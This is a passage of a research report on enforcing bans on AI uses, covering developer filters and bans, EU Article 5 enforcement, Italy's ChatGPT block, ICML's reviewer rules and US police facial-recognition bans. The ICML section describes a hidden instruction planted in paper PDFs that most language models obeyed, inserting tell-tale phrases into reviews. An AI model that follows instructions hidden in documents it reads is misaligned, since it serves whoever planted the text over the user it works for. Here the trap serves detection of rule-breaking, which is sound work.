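A much larger share of investigations is justified if the developer counts flags per account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and 100 of those accounts send all 1,000 banned requests. The developer investigates only accounts with at least three flags. If the filter's mistakes are random, the developer will investigate almost all 100 offenders and about 114 innocent users, so nearly half of the investigations are justified.

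Filters don't make mistakes at random. A toxicologist will set one off every week through ordinary work, while a careful offender can avoid detection by spreading requests across several accounts. Still, an account's history can help distinguish people whose individual requests are identical. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. A pensioner checking a suspicious message and a fraudster polishing it may paste in the same words, but the fraudster's account is more likely to contain many versions of the message in several languages.

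Even with the account's history and a human reviewer, a company can misjudge a user. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account for violating its usage policy, after its software detected the account and reviewers examined it. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24 (2026) reported that staff had considered telling the police and decided against it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning that the company then required for a referral to police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account. After the attacker's name became public, it also discovered a second account belonging to the attacker, which its system for finding repeat offenders had missed.

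### The developers' own bans

Developers write their own lists of banned uses, called acceptable use policies, into their terms of service or the licences for their models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 and the start-up Writer's had 14. Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each in 26 policies. Only seven policies mentioned surveillance and four mentioned plagiarism. The developers alone decided what to forbid, and they could negotiate private contracts allowing uses that their public policies banned.

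Klyman found much less information about enforcement. Klyman reports that, in a 2023 index of ten leading developers, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two justified enforcement to users. Klyman also mentions that some public libraries' acceptable use policies for 3D printers forbid patrons to print untraceable guns. Librarians can at least inspect the printed objects.

The largest companies now describe their methods in more detail. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists automated classifiers, blocklists, user reports and human review. Penalties range from a warning to account loss, and users can appeal. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running versions of its model, Claude, alongside users' conversations, each looking for a particular kind of violation. Both companies also use hash matching, which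 compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.

Hash matching avoids most of the difficulty with rare uses, because it looks for files that somebody has already identified. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, 12,614 of them from hash matches (Anthropic 2026). Classifiers that look for previously unknown abuse material produced 2,018. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports for the same six months but gives no total of banned accounts.

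Anthropic does publish such totals. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half. Between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

These totals include people Anthropic banned for opening accounts from countries it doesn't serve or for breaking other terms of service, so they don't measure misuse alone. The jump could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users, or more accounts from unsupported countries, and the published totals don't separate these causes.

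The record of appeals is a little more informative. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. That is about a tenth of the appeals, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, but fewer than four in a thousand of all the bans. The true error rate could lie well outside that range, because some wrongly banned people never appealed and Anthropic may have rejected some appeals it should have granted.

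Mistakes can also come from faults unrelated to judging content. On 5 June 2026, one such fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended some users for nearly three hours, according to IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

User reports could supply context that the software lacks, if someone acts on them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a 2025 test in which researchers used the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI replied only once within two weeks and did not indicate which report it was answering.

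### When anyone can download the model

Once a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer receives no requests and keeps no account history. The developer can attach a list of banned uses to the licence, as many do, but will rarely learn of a breach. Klyman wrote in 2024 that no one had tested in law whether developers could enforce the restrictions in one common family of these licences, and that few people would be paid to enforce them.

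The licence may still have some effect. Klyman points out that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy without enforcement. A bank whose lawyers read licences will probably comply, but a person making nude pictures of a colleague probably won't read the licence.

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its servers, and that company can see the requests. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their rule would cover a cloud service but not a model that someone runs on a laptop, where only the user sees the requests and other people can notice the use only by its results.

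### App makers, employers and shops

App makers know what their products are for. The company that made the speech-analysis app knows whether it advertised the app for coaching staff or for sorting customer complaints. It also sees a narrower range of requests than the developer does, so its filter for one kind of misuse may be right more often. But an app can hide its users from the developer, who may see one business account sending requests on behalf of thousands of people. Unless the app maker passes on some identifier for each person, the developer can't track any one person's requests over time.

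The deployer usually knows the most. A call-centre manager who uses software to score agents' voices, for example, knows whose voices are on the recordings and what will happen to the scores. Many such rules rely on deployers to monitor themselves, which is a weak check because the deployer is also the person the ban is meant to stop. A colleague or a trade union may object, but only if they know about the scoring, and the agents may never find out.

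App stores see a product's description, its advertising and its customers' complaints. Payment firms see who is selling and how much money comes in. Neither sees users' requests, so they can act against an app that promises to undress anyone from one photograph, but they can do little about a chatbot that some people use for the same thing. Removing the chatbot would end all its lawful uses too. The European Commission's decision to start with app stores and search engines therefore makes sense for dedicated nudify apps, but would make much less sense for emotion recognition at work.

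Companies that had no part in supplying the AI see some of the best evidence of banned uses. An email provider can scan the link in a phishing message, and a social network can see that 200 new accounts are posting the same story. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences with companies like these. They acknowledge that this places a great burden on the rest of society, and argue that developers who profit from AI's good uses should bear some of the burden of the bad ones.

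### Public authorities and Article 5

Public authorities can demand evidence that providers would not give anyone else. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that national authorities can monitor systems remotely and obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. Source code may show that an app labels voices as irritable, but the authority still has to find out whose voices a customer uploaded. Authorities depend heavily on complaints, which any person or company can make and which the Commission calls essential to enforcement.

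Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate the authorities that receive the complaints. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act, found that nine of the 27 had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires. Twelve had only a pending bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

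Germany has since put its Federal Network Agency in charge of market surveillance and complaints, under a law in force from 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Denmark's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine because of a 2025 law, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had not yet designated a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. The two sources may be describing different duties, since B.T. was writing about rules on labelling chatbots and AI-generated content.

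No authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 5 by early December 2026, 22 months after the first prohibitions took effect. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a different matter as the Act's first enforcement test. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. These powers cover what developers do and don't let the Commission see what happens inside a call centre.

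The lack of cases is weak evidence that people are complying. Several countries had no authority to open a case, and a worker whose employer secretly scored their voice would not have known to complain. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), limited staff and money had also hampered enforcement, and the EU's AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit.

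The penalties may also deter small offenders less than the headline figure suggests. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7 percent of turnover for large companies, but the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms. A nudify app with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €14,000, even though its store page would make it one of the easiest offenders to recognise.

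## Do people obey bans on chatbots they can still reach?

Almost no breaches of Article 5 have come to light so far, but researchers have measured what people did under a few narrower bans on chatbots. In each case, anyone determined to use a chatbot could still reach one, often within minutes.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, partly because of the breach and partly because, it said, OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) adds that ChatGPT gave out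 inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13.

The order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, bound only OpenAI, which complied almost completely by blocking ChatGPT for anyone who connected from Italy. People in Italy who kept using it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, did not breach the order. The Garante objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, but the block covered every use of ChatGPT, including translation.

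The two sides met by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the authority set its terms in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven conditions by 30 April, most of them about information and rights. For example, it had to explain how it used personal data for training, and give people tools to object to that use and to correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data. The seventh condition was an age gate, which a 12-year-old could pass by entering a false age. Two more conditions, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

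ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI told the Garante what it had changed, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The block was therefore a temporary ban with conditions for ending it, which is a common pattern. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the information campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead supervisor before the Garante decided.

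### What Italian programmers did

The block began suddenly and applied only to Italy, which made it a useful natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published their first results, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while it was still in force. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. If activity changed after the block in Italy but not in the other two countries, the block was the likely cause.

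Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day is ordinarily only about 2.4 percent. It fell by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or about half, on the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation showed none either.

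The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and compared the four working days after the block with the same days a week earlier. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer reports of bugs and other problems. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the higher acceptance rate remained significant, but the rise in quantity was only marginally significant.

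They also looked for signs of evasion. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose 52 points above the level they estimated from other EU countries. Google scales these figures to a country's own peak, so they don't measure the share of Italians who were looking for a VPN. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, barely rose overall, but connections through its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to block, were about 9 percent higher that week.

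Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret this as people looking for a way round the block and finding one. It could also mean that some people gave up. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work machines. The block also didn't cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so programmers had a legal substitute.

A longer study suggests that many Italians did without ChatGPT during the block. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4 percent, and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. A loss of that size over the whole block would be hard to explain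 if nearly everyone had been back on ChatGPT by the end of the first week.

Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners briefly did better without it. Both could be right if beginners first benefited from losing a distraction, or a source of wrong answers, and later missed the help. The longer study is the better guide to whether the block affected work, because four days in the week before Easter is a short time to judge programmers. Neither study counted the Italians who got back into ChatGPT.

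### Reviewers who agreed not to use a chatbot

Bans on chatbots in peer review apply to individuals, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has measured compliance in several ways at once. Computer science conferences vet full papers much as journals do in other fields, and researchers need acceptances for their careers. ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023, so reviewers have good reason to want help.

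ICML banned reviewers from using language models altogether in 2025, but for 2026 it had two rules. Under the conservative rule, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. Under the permissive rule, they could use one to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the conservative rule, and 29 percent of papers did. Nearly all the reviewers bound by the conservative rule had either chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

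*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers used a trap to enforce the conservative rule. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would then submit the phrases too. Most of the models they tested followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the trap and was only mentioning it.

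The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under the conservative rule. Many ICML reviewers are also authors, who must review in return for having their own papers considered. The conference rejected 497 papers because 398 of these "reciprocal" reviewers had broken the rule. Of the 506 reviewers caught, 51 had used a model in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers removed them from the pool and deleted all their reviews.

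Agarwal and colleagues admit that the trap was easy to avoid and probably caught only the most careless users. News of it was public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer who rewrote the chatbot's text would have escaped it. But it produced almost no false accusations. The organisers put the chance of one or more false matches among the 53,000 conservative reviews at about 1 in 10,000. General detectors of AI text can't match that rate, and they often misclassify human reviews polished by a chatbot as written by one.

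### Three measurements of one rule

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped organise the conference, measured compliance in two other ways in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. They ran an anonymous survey in July, which 1,486 reviewers and committee members completed. They also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. The sample included 1,000 reviews by people whom the conference had randomly assigned to one rule or the other.

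| Measure | Conservative rule (no use) | Permissive rule (limited use) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% | Misses anyone who edits the text |
| Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% | Relies on honesty, and few people answered |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written, random groups only | 51.8% | 64.6% | May count light corrections as AI text |

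The three figures for the conservative rule all describe the same conference in the same spring, but they range from 1.5 percent to about half, partly because they don't measure quite the same thing. The survey counts people, so a reviewer who used a chatbot for one review out of five appears as a user. It probably understates the breaches, because fewer than one in ten of those eligible answered and the organisers had excluded everyone they had caught. Pangram may overstate them, since a grammar tool that the rule allowed could make a human review look mixed.

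The comparison between randomly assigned reviewers matters more than the level of AI use in any group, because most reviewers had a say in which rule they got, and people who choose a ban are more likely to obey it. The randomly assigned reviewers had all said they would accept either rule, so a gap between their two groups can be attributed to the rule itself. The ban cut the share of reviews with signs of AI by only about a fifth, from about 65 percent to 52. Kim and colleagues found similar acceptance rates and scores under both rules, and slightly longer reviews under the permissive one.

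In the survey, 36.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive rule also admitted at least one use that it forbade, a higher rate than among those who were not supposed to use a model at all. Part of the gap may reflect who chose which rule, but the permissive rule was also harder to keep. In the same chat window, a reviewer could ask a chatbot to clarify a passage but not to summarise the paper, and could ask about related work but not about weaknesses. Reviewers who broke the rules often cited their workload and uncertainty about what was allowed.

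### Where the rules were looser

According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), NeurIPS 2025 and FAccT 2025 banned language models from the core tasks of reviewing, while the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed them in 2026. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a model, held them responsible for the result, and threatened to reject the papers of anyone who posted reviews full of false claims or invented references. This policy is closer to an outcome prohibition than a ban on use, since the offence is posting a bad review.

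Pangram ran its detector on all the ICLR 2026 reviews and classed 15,899, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits if the problem looks large. However, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, got a similar figure with their own detector, which they trained on reviews from 2021 and others generated by a single model. It flagged 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022, which were mostly or entirely written before ChatGPT existed, and 20 percent of those from 2025. At *Nature Communications*, the flagged share rose from zero to 12 percent over the same years.

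The randomised result shows an effect that a comparison between the two conferences would miss. Pangram found signs of AI in roughly half of the reviews under both policies, which makes the ICML ban seem to have done little. But the conferences had different reviewers, and Pangram may have changed its detector between the two analyses, so the randomised result is better evidence.

### Therapy by chatbot

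In 2025 Illinois and Nevada applied the same idea to therapy, a much more sensitive use. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected breaches and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

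Licensed therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing, and ticking a box on general terms of use doesn't count. Therapists may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make decisions on its own, produce treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed, or detect emotions or mental states. EU law forbids such detection only at work and in education.

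The Act never mentions general-purpose chatbots. It broadly defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" somebody's mental or behavioural health. If a man in Illinois tells ChatGPT that he can't stop panicking, and it talks him through a breathing exercise, it may well improve his mental health. But OpenAI offers a general assistant, and Illinois would have to argue that the company was providing therapy by answering him. The Act's list of therapeutic communication does include reassurance in response to distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting, and that part of the law restricts licensed professionals.

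Wellness products have a clearer case for exemption, because the Act does not apply to self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". An app that calls itself an AI therapist is therefore unlikely to qualify, while one with similar software and more modest advertising has a good defence. The department or a court would have to decide whether an interactive chatbot counts as self-help material.

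Nevada's law has a similar gap. It bars companies from suggesting that an AI system can provide professional mental health care and from offering one specifically programmed to do so, with penalties of up to $15,000. It does not clearly cover a chatbot programmed to answer almost anything.

The companies most exposed to these laws responded quickly. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app built for therapy, had blocked users in Illinois, with a message complaining that the law did not restrict general chatbots. Earkick, a smaller app, had stopped describing its chatbot as a counsellor and now called it a chatbot for self-care. Earkick's change was mostly in wording, an early sign of the relabelling that has followed other bans on a larger scale.

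Neither law binds the person seeking help, so using a chatbot for comfort is not in itself a breach. Such use was already common when the laws passed. In a spring 2025 survey, about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice, RAND researchers reported in *JAMA Network Open* that November. Complaints are unlikely to reveal much, because people who find a chatbot helpful have no reason to report it and those it harms may not know to contact a state licensing department.

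### Schools, forums and offices

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, over fears about cheating and inaccurate answers. Pupils could still use it for homework on their phones or at home. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy and wrote that the first reaction had overlooked how the technology could help pupils and teachers. Nobody seems to have measured whether pupils used ChatGPT less during the four-month block, and data from the block could hardly have shown this, since it covered only the city's own devices and networks.

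Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, banned generated answers in December 2022, saying, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, that chatbots were too rarely correct. Volunteer moderators enforced the ban and had to judge by reading whether an answer was generated. In 2023 the company told them to stop removing most answers merely because they looked generated, arguing that this punished innocent users, and many of the moderators went on strike. The ban formally stayed in place throughout. Research that Bonabi and colleagues cite found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT appeared. A programmer who wanted a generated answer could get it directly from a chatbot instead of asking on the forum.

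Workplace rules seem to work no better. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and more than half had hidden their use of it or presented its output as their own. The first figure covers breaches of any AI policy, including rules about what data staff may upload, so it doesn't measure how often people break outright bans. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence suggesting that scientific journals' AI policies have also failed to produce reliable disclosure or restrain AI-assisted writing.

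### Detection, penalties and substitutes

These cases differ too much to rank firmly, but compliance was clearest where the ban applied to a supplier whose behaviour outsiders could check. Anyone in Rome could see that ChatGPT no longer loaded, and a regulator in Illinois can read an app's advertising. Compliance was harder to establish for reviewers and pupils, because outsiders could not see a reviewer's second browser window or a pupil's phone at home.

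A harsh penalty does not make up for weak detection. If about half of the 53,000 conservative reviews at ICML involved AI, as Pangram's results suggest, the trap caught around 3 percent of them. About 27 percent of submissions were accepted that year, so the average author lost roughly a quarter of an accepted paper to a rejection imposed as a penalty. With a 3 percent chance of getting caught, the expected loss from using a chatbot for one review was less than a hundredth of an accepted paper. A reviewer who edited the chatbot's text before submitting it risked even less.

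The random groups show that the ban changed what some reviewers did, although a purely self-interested reviewer would have ignored it. They most likely complied because they had agreed to the rule, perhaps helped by the reminders that the conference displayed on every paper they reviewed. Reviewers could also manage without a chatbot by working a few more hours. These conditions make ICML a fairly favourable case, and such a ban would probably work less well among people who had never agreed to it.

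Substitutes mainly affect what a ban achieves once people obey it. The Italian programmers had Copilot and VPNs but still lost some output, so either the substitutes were imperfect or not everybody used them. In Illinois, the substitute for a therapy app is a general chatbot that many people already have on their phones. Even if every therapy app in the state complied with the Act, the man in Peoria could still talk to ChatGPT all night.

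## What happened when US cities and states banned police facial recognition?

The American bans on police facial recognition are the best documented bans on any use of AI, although the records have large gaps. Reviewers and pupils leave few traces of the chatbots they use, but a police officer who isn't allowed to run a face search has to ask somebody else for one, often by email, and public records laws let journalists read many of those emails. Some cities also require their police to report every year on their surveillance technology.

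Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. The bans stopped particular police forces from using it, but the same kind of software remained in use in phones, shops, airports and federal agencies. An officer who wanted a search could usually find someone nearby who was allowed to run it.

### The spread of the bans

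San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the first ban in May 2019. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces it to a false arrest in 2014, when an automated licence-plate reader mistook a woman's Lexus for a stolen car and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. According to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, the city's police had tested face matching between 2013 and 2017 but weren't using it when the ban passed. The ban didn't apply to businesses, residents, the airport or the port.

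Oakland, Berkeley and several places in Massachusetts followed within a year. Many more bans came after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Austin passed its ban the next month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants (MacMillan 2024, The Washington Post). About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020. Minneapolis, King County in Washington, and the states of Virginia and Maine passed bans in 2021. After that, almost no new places adopted them.

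Published counts of the bans differ. Early in 2021, The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17. In 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted to ban police use. The later count includes bans passed after the first count, and a count of votes can include places such as New Orleans that have since changed their policy. Some lists also include Baltimore, whose ban never applied to the police.

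### Phones that recognise their owners

San Francisco's original ordinance made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or information obtained from it. On a literal reading, this covered any city phone that unlocks by recognizing a face.

In December 2019, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to replace its ban on possessing general-purpose devices that have face recognition with a ban on using the function. *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) allows a department to possess such a device if the manufacturer built the function in, the department needs the device for something else, the function cannot be deleted, and nobody uses it.

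Under the ordinance, a department that accidentally receives a face match also doesn't break the law, provided it never asked for the match and logs it in its annual report. Anyone who wants to sue over a breach must first notify the city and give it 30 days to correct the problem. It is unclear what would count as correcting a search that has already happened.

### Borrowed access

A city can bind only its own staff, so a ban's effect depends on whether they may use a match that someone else found. Borrowed access means getting the result of a banned use from someone the ban does not cover. The Markup found that officials in six of the 17 places it examined had acknowledged such loopholes.

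Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government body operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member, voted for it under protest and told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." Ordinances in Boston, Madison and Alameda had similar wording. In Massachusetts, Easthampton's police said they could use matches from other police forces but not from businesses, while Northampton's police chief said both were allowed. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed with the Northampton chief, since that city's ban forbids spending even staff time on facial recognition, but officers would follow the chief's interpretation.

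San Francisco and Austin had tried to close this loophole by banning both the software and the use of information obtained from it, but officers in both cities still borrowed access.

In a letter to the supervisors, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) described four requests by two officers for facial recognition searches. In May 2020 one officer twice sent photographs to a fusion centre, an office where different police forces pool information, to try to identify suspects in two robberies and an assault. In June 2021 another officer sent pictures of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. An officer recognised the stabbing suspect from a bulletin, without any software.

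MacMillan counts five requests, apparently because one of the four covered two crimes, and Biometric Update reports that the department admitted to six. The department held its first training session on the law in September 2020, 14 months after the law took effect, so the first officer may not have known about the ban. The second officer has less of an excuse, because the department had sent everyone a bulletin about the ban more than four months before the stabbing.

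Investigators examined all the requests. A department spokesman told MacMillan that the requests were unauthorised and had broken the ordinance, but would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The city did not penalise the department. In 2024 Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, sued, alleging that the breaches were more widespread than the police admitted and that the police had withheld required reports.

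The searches in Austin were more productive. Police there received at least 13 sets of results from Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away whose police subscribed to Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of pictures taken from the internet. MacMillan obtained emails from May 2022 to January 2024 in which Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. One Austin officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photographs, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault.

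One Leander officer ran most of the searches. An Austin detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had passed on his name, so detectives evidently knew about the practice. Austin's police department told MacMillan that neither it nor the city had authorised the searches and that it had begun an investigation.

Police sometimes get the results of another agency's face search without asking for one. In 2020 San Francisco's police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked other forces to help identify him. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre that runs a face search on every such photograph, sent back a name. The police said several officers had already recognised the man. Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, later told MacMillan that the force commonly circulated photographs in this way and could deny having asked for a face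 search. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

Boudin's claim would be hard to test because sending out bulletins is ordinary police work. San Francisco's exception for unsolicited matches makes sense for a detective who is emailed a name without expecting it. But a police force that knows its neighbours will run a facial recognition search can get the same name without asking for it, and so without breaking the rule.

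The recorded breaches are few, but they are only a minimum, because San Francisco's police reported on themselves and Austin's searches became public because officers made them by email rather than by telephone. There is also no good baseline, since San Francisco's police weren't using the software before the ban. Still, an officer in Austin had to find someone in another town willing to help, while an officer in Leander could open the program at a desk. This inconvenience probably prevented many routine searches, even if it didn't prevent the ones detectives cared about most.

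### Four bans that ended

Four early bans had ended by January 2023. Legislators voted to end two of them, and two expired.

| Place | Who could not use it | How the ban ended | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Local and campus police | The legislature replaced it from July 2022 | A list of permitted uses, with accuracy tests |
| New Orleans | City police | The council repealed it in July 2022 | Searches for violent crimes and missing people, with reports to the council |
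| Baltimore | Businesses, residents and city agencies, but not the police | It expired at the end of 2022 | A Maryland law on police searches, from October 2024 |
| California | Police, on cameras that officers wear or carry | It expired in January 2023 | No statewide rules in its place |

Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it, and a year later, in 2022, the legislature did. Reuters (2022) linked the end of the ban, and the pressure on bans elsewhere, to rising crime and increased lobbying by the software's developers. Police may now use the software for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a dead body, if it scored at least 98 percent in federal accuracy tests, but they can't rely on a match to show probable cause. Virginia also forbids indiscriminate live facial recognition, according to *Project Dystopia*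 (Agaro, 2025), so the repeal let police search photographs again but not scan crowds.

California's ban expired without a repeal vote because the law had a three-year limit and a 2022 bill to extend it failed. A bill in the next session would have set permanent rules. Police could have used a match only as an investigative aid, never as the sole basis for an arrest, and would have had to publish a yearly summary of their searches (California Legislature, 2023). That bill did not become law either, which left California with no specific statewide rule. Most people on either side probably had not wanted that outcome.

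Baltimore's ordinance banned face matching by supermarkets and landlords, but the council could not stop the police from using it because the state controlled the city's police department. Maryland eventually regulated police face searches through a state law that also restricted live identification.

### The repeal in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police facial recognition and predictive policing software in December 2020. The vote came a month after The Lens revealed that police were using face matching, following years of denials (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). The council expected to add more restrictions later.

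Then the number of murders rose and the police force shrank. The mayor, the police and the NOLA Coalition, an alliance of more than a hundred businesses and local groups, pressed the council to lift the ban. Jason Williams, who had helped to write the ban as a council member, was district attorney by 2022 and told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool", according to Verite News (2023).

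The council lifted the ban in July 2022. Verite News names four members who voted in favour and two who voted against. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) gives the result as 5 to 2, but also reports that one of the seven members, Helena Moreno, was absent, which leaves only six votes.

Police1 reported that Moreno's absence also prevented the council from passing amendments that would have required a judge's approval to use the software and barred its use in investigations of abortion or gay sex. Two weeks later the council unanimously passed a separate ordinance that contained the protections on abortion and consensual sex. It left out the requirement for a judge's approval because the city's criminal court judges said they did not yet understand the technology well enough to rule on its use. The police had to send their requests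 to a state fusion centre and report every quarter on how many they had made and whether any had led to an arrest.

### Rising murders and thirteen searches

The case for repeal rested on a rise in murders. Reuters reported in May 2022 that homicides in New Orleans had risen 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told reporters, "Technology is needed to solve these crimes."

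The murder figures are a poor argument against the ban. Part of the rise came before the ban took effect in 2021, and murders also rose over the same period in American cities without such a ban. Police could reasonably reply that the cause of the murders doesn't matter if facial recognition helps solve them, but they would need evidence that it does. Police1 reported that when a council member asked an official at the repeal debate how often police had used the technology before the ban, and with what results, the official had no data.

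Better data came after the repeal. Verite News reported that officers made 15 requests for a face search between October 2022 and July 2023, all concerning Black suspects. They cancelled one because they had identified the suspect by other means, and the department refused another because identity fraud was not a violent crime. Of the 13 searches that went ahead, five produced a name. The council's consultant described two of the five as "bad matches". In another case the police arrested a different man, and two cases were still open. The police arrested nobody whom the software had identified.

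Ng (2023) later analysed the records for Politico in *‘Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist’* and similarly found that most searches failed to identify anyone.

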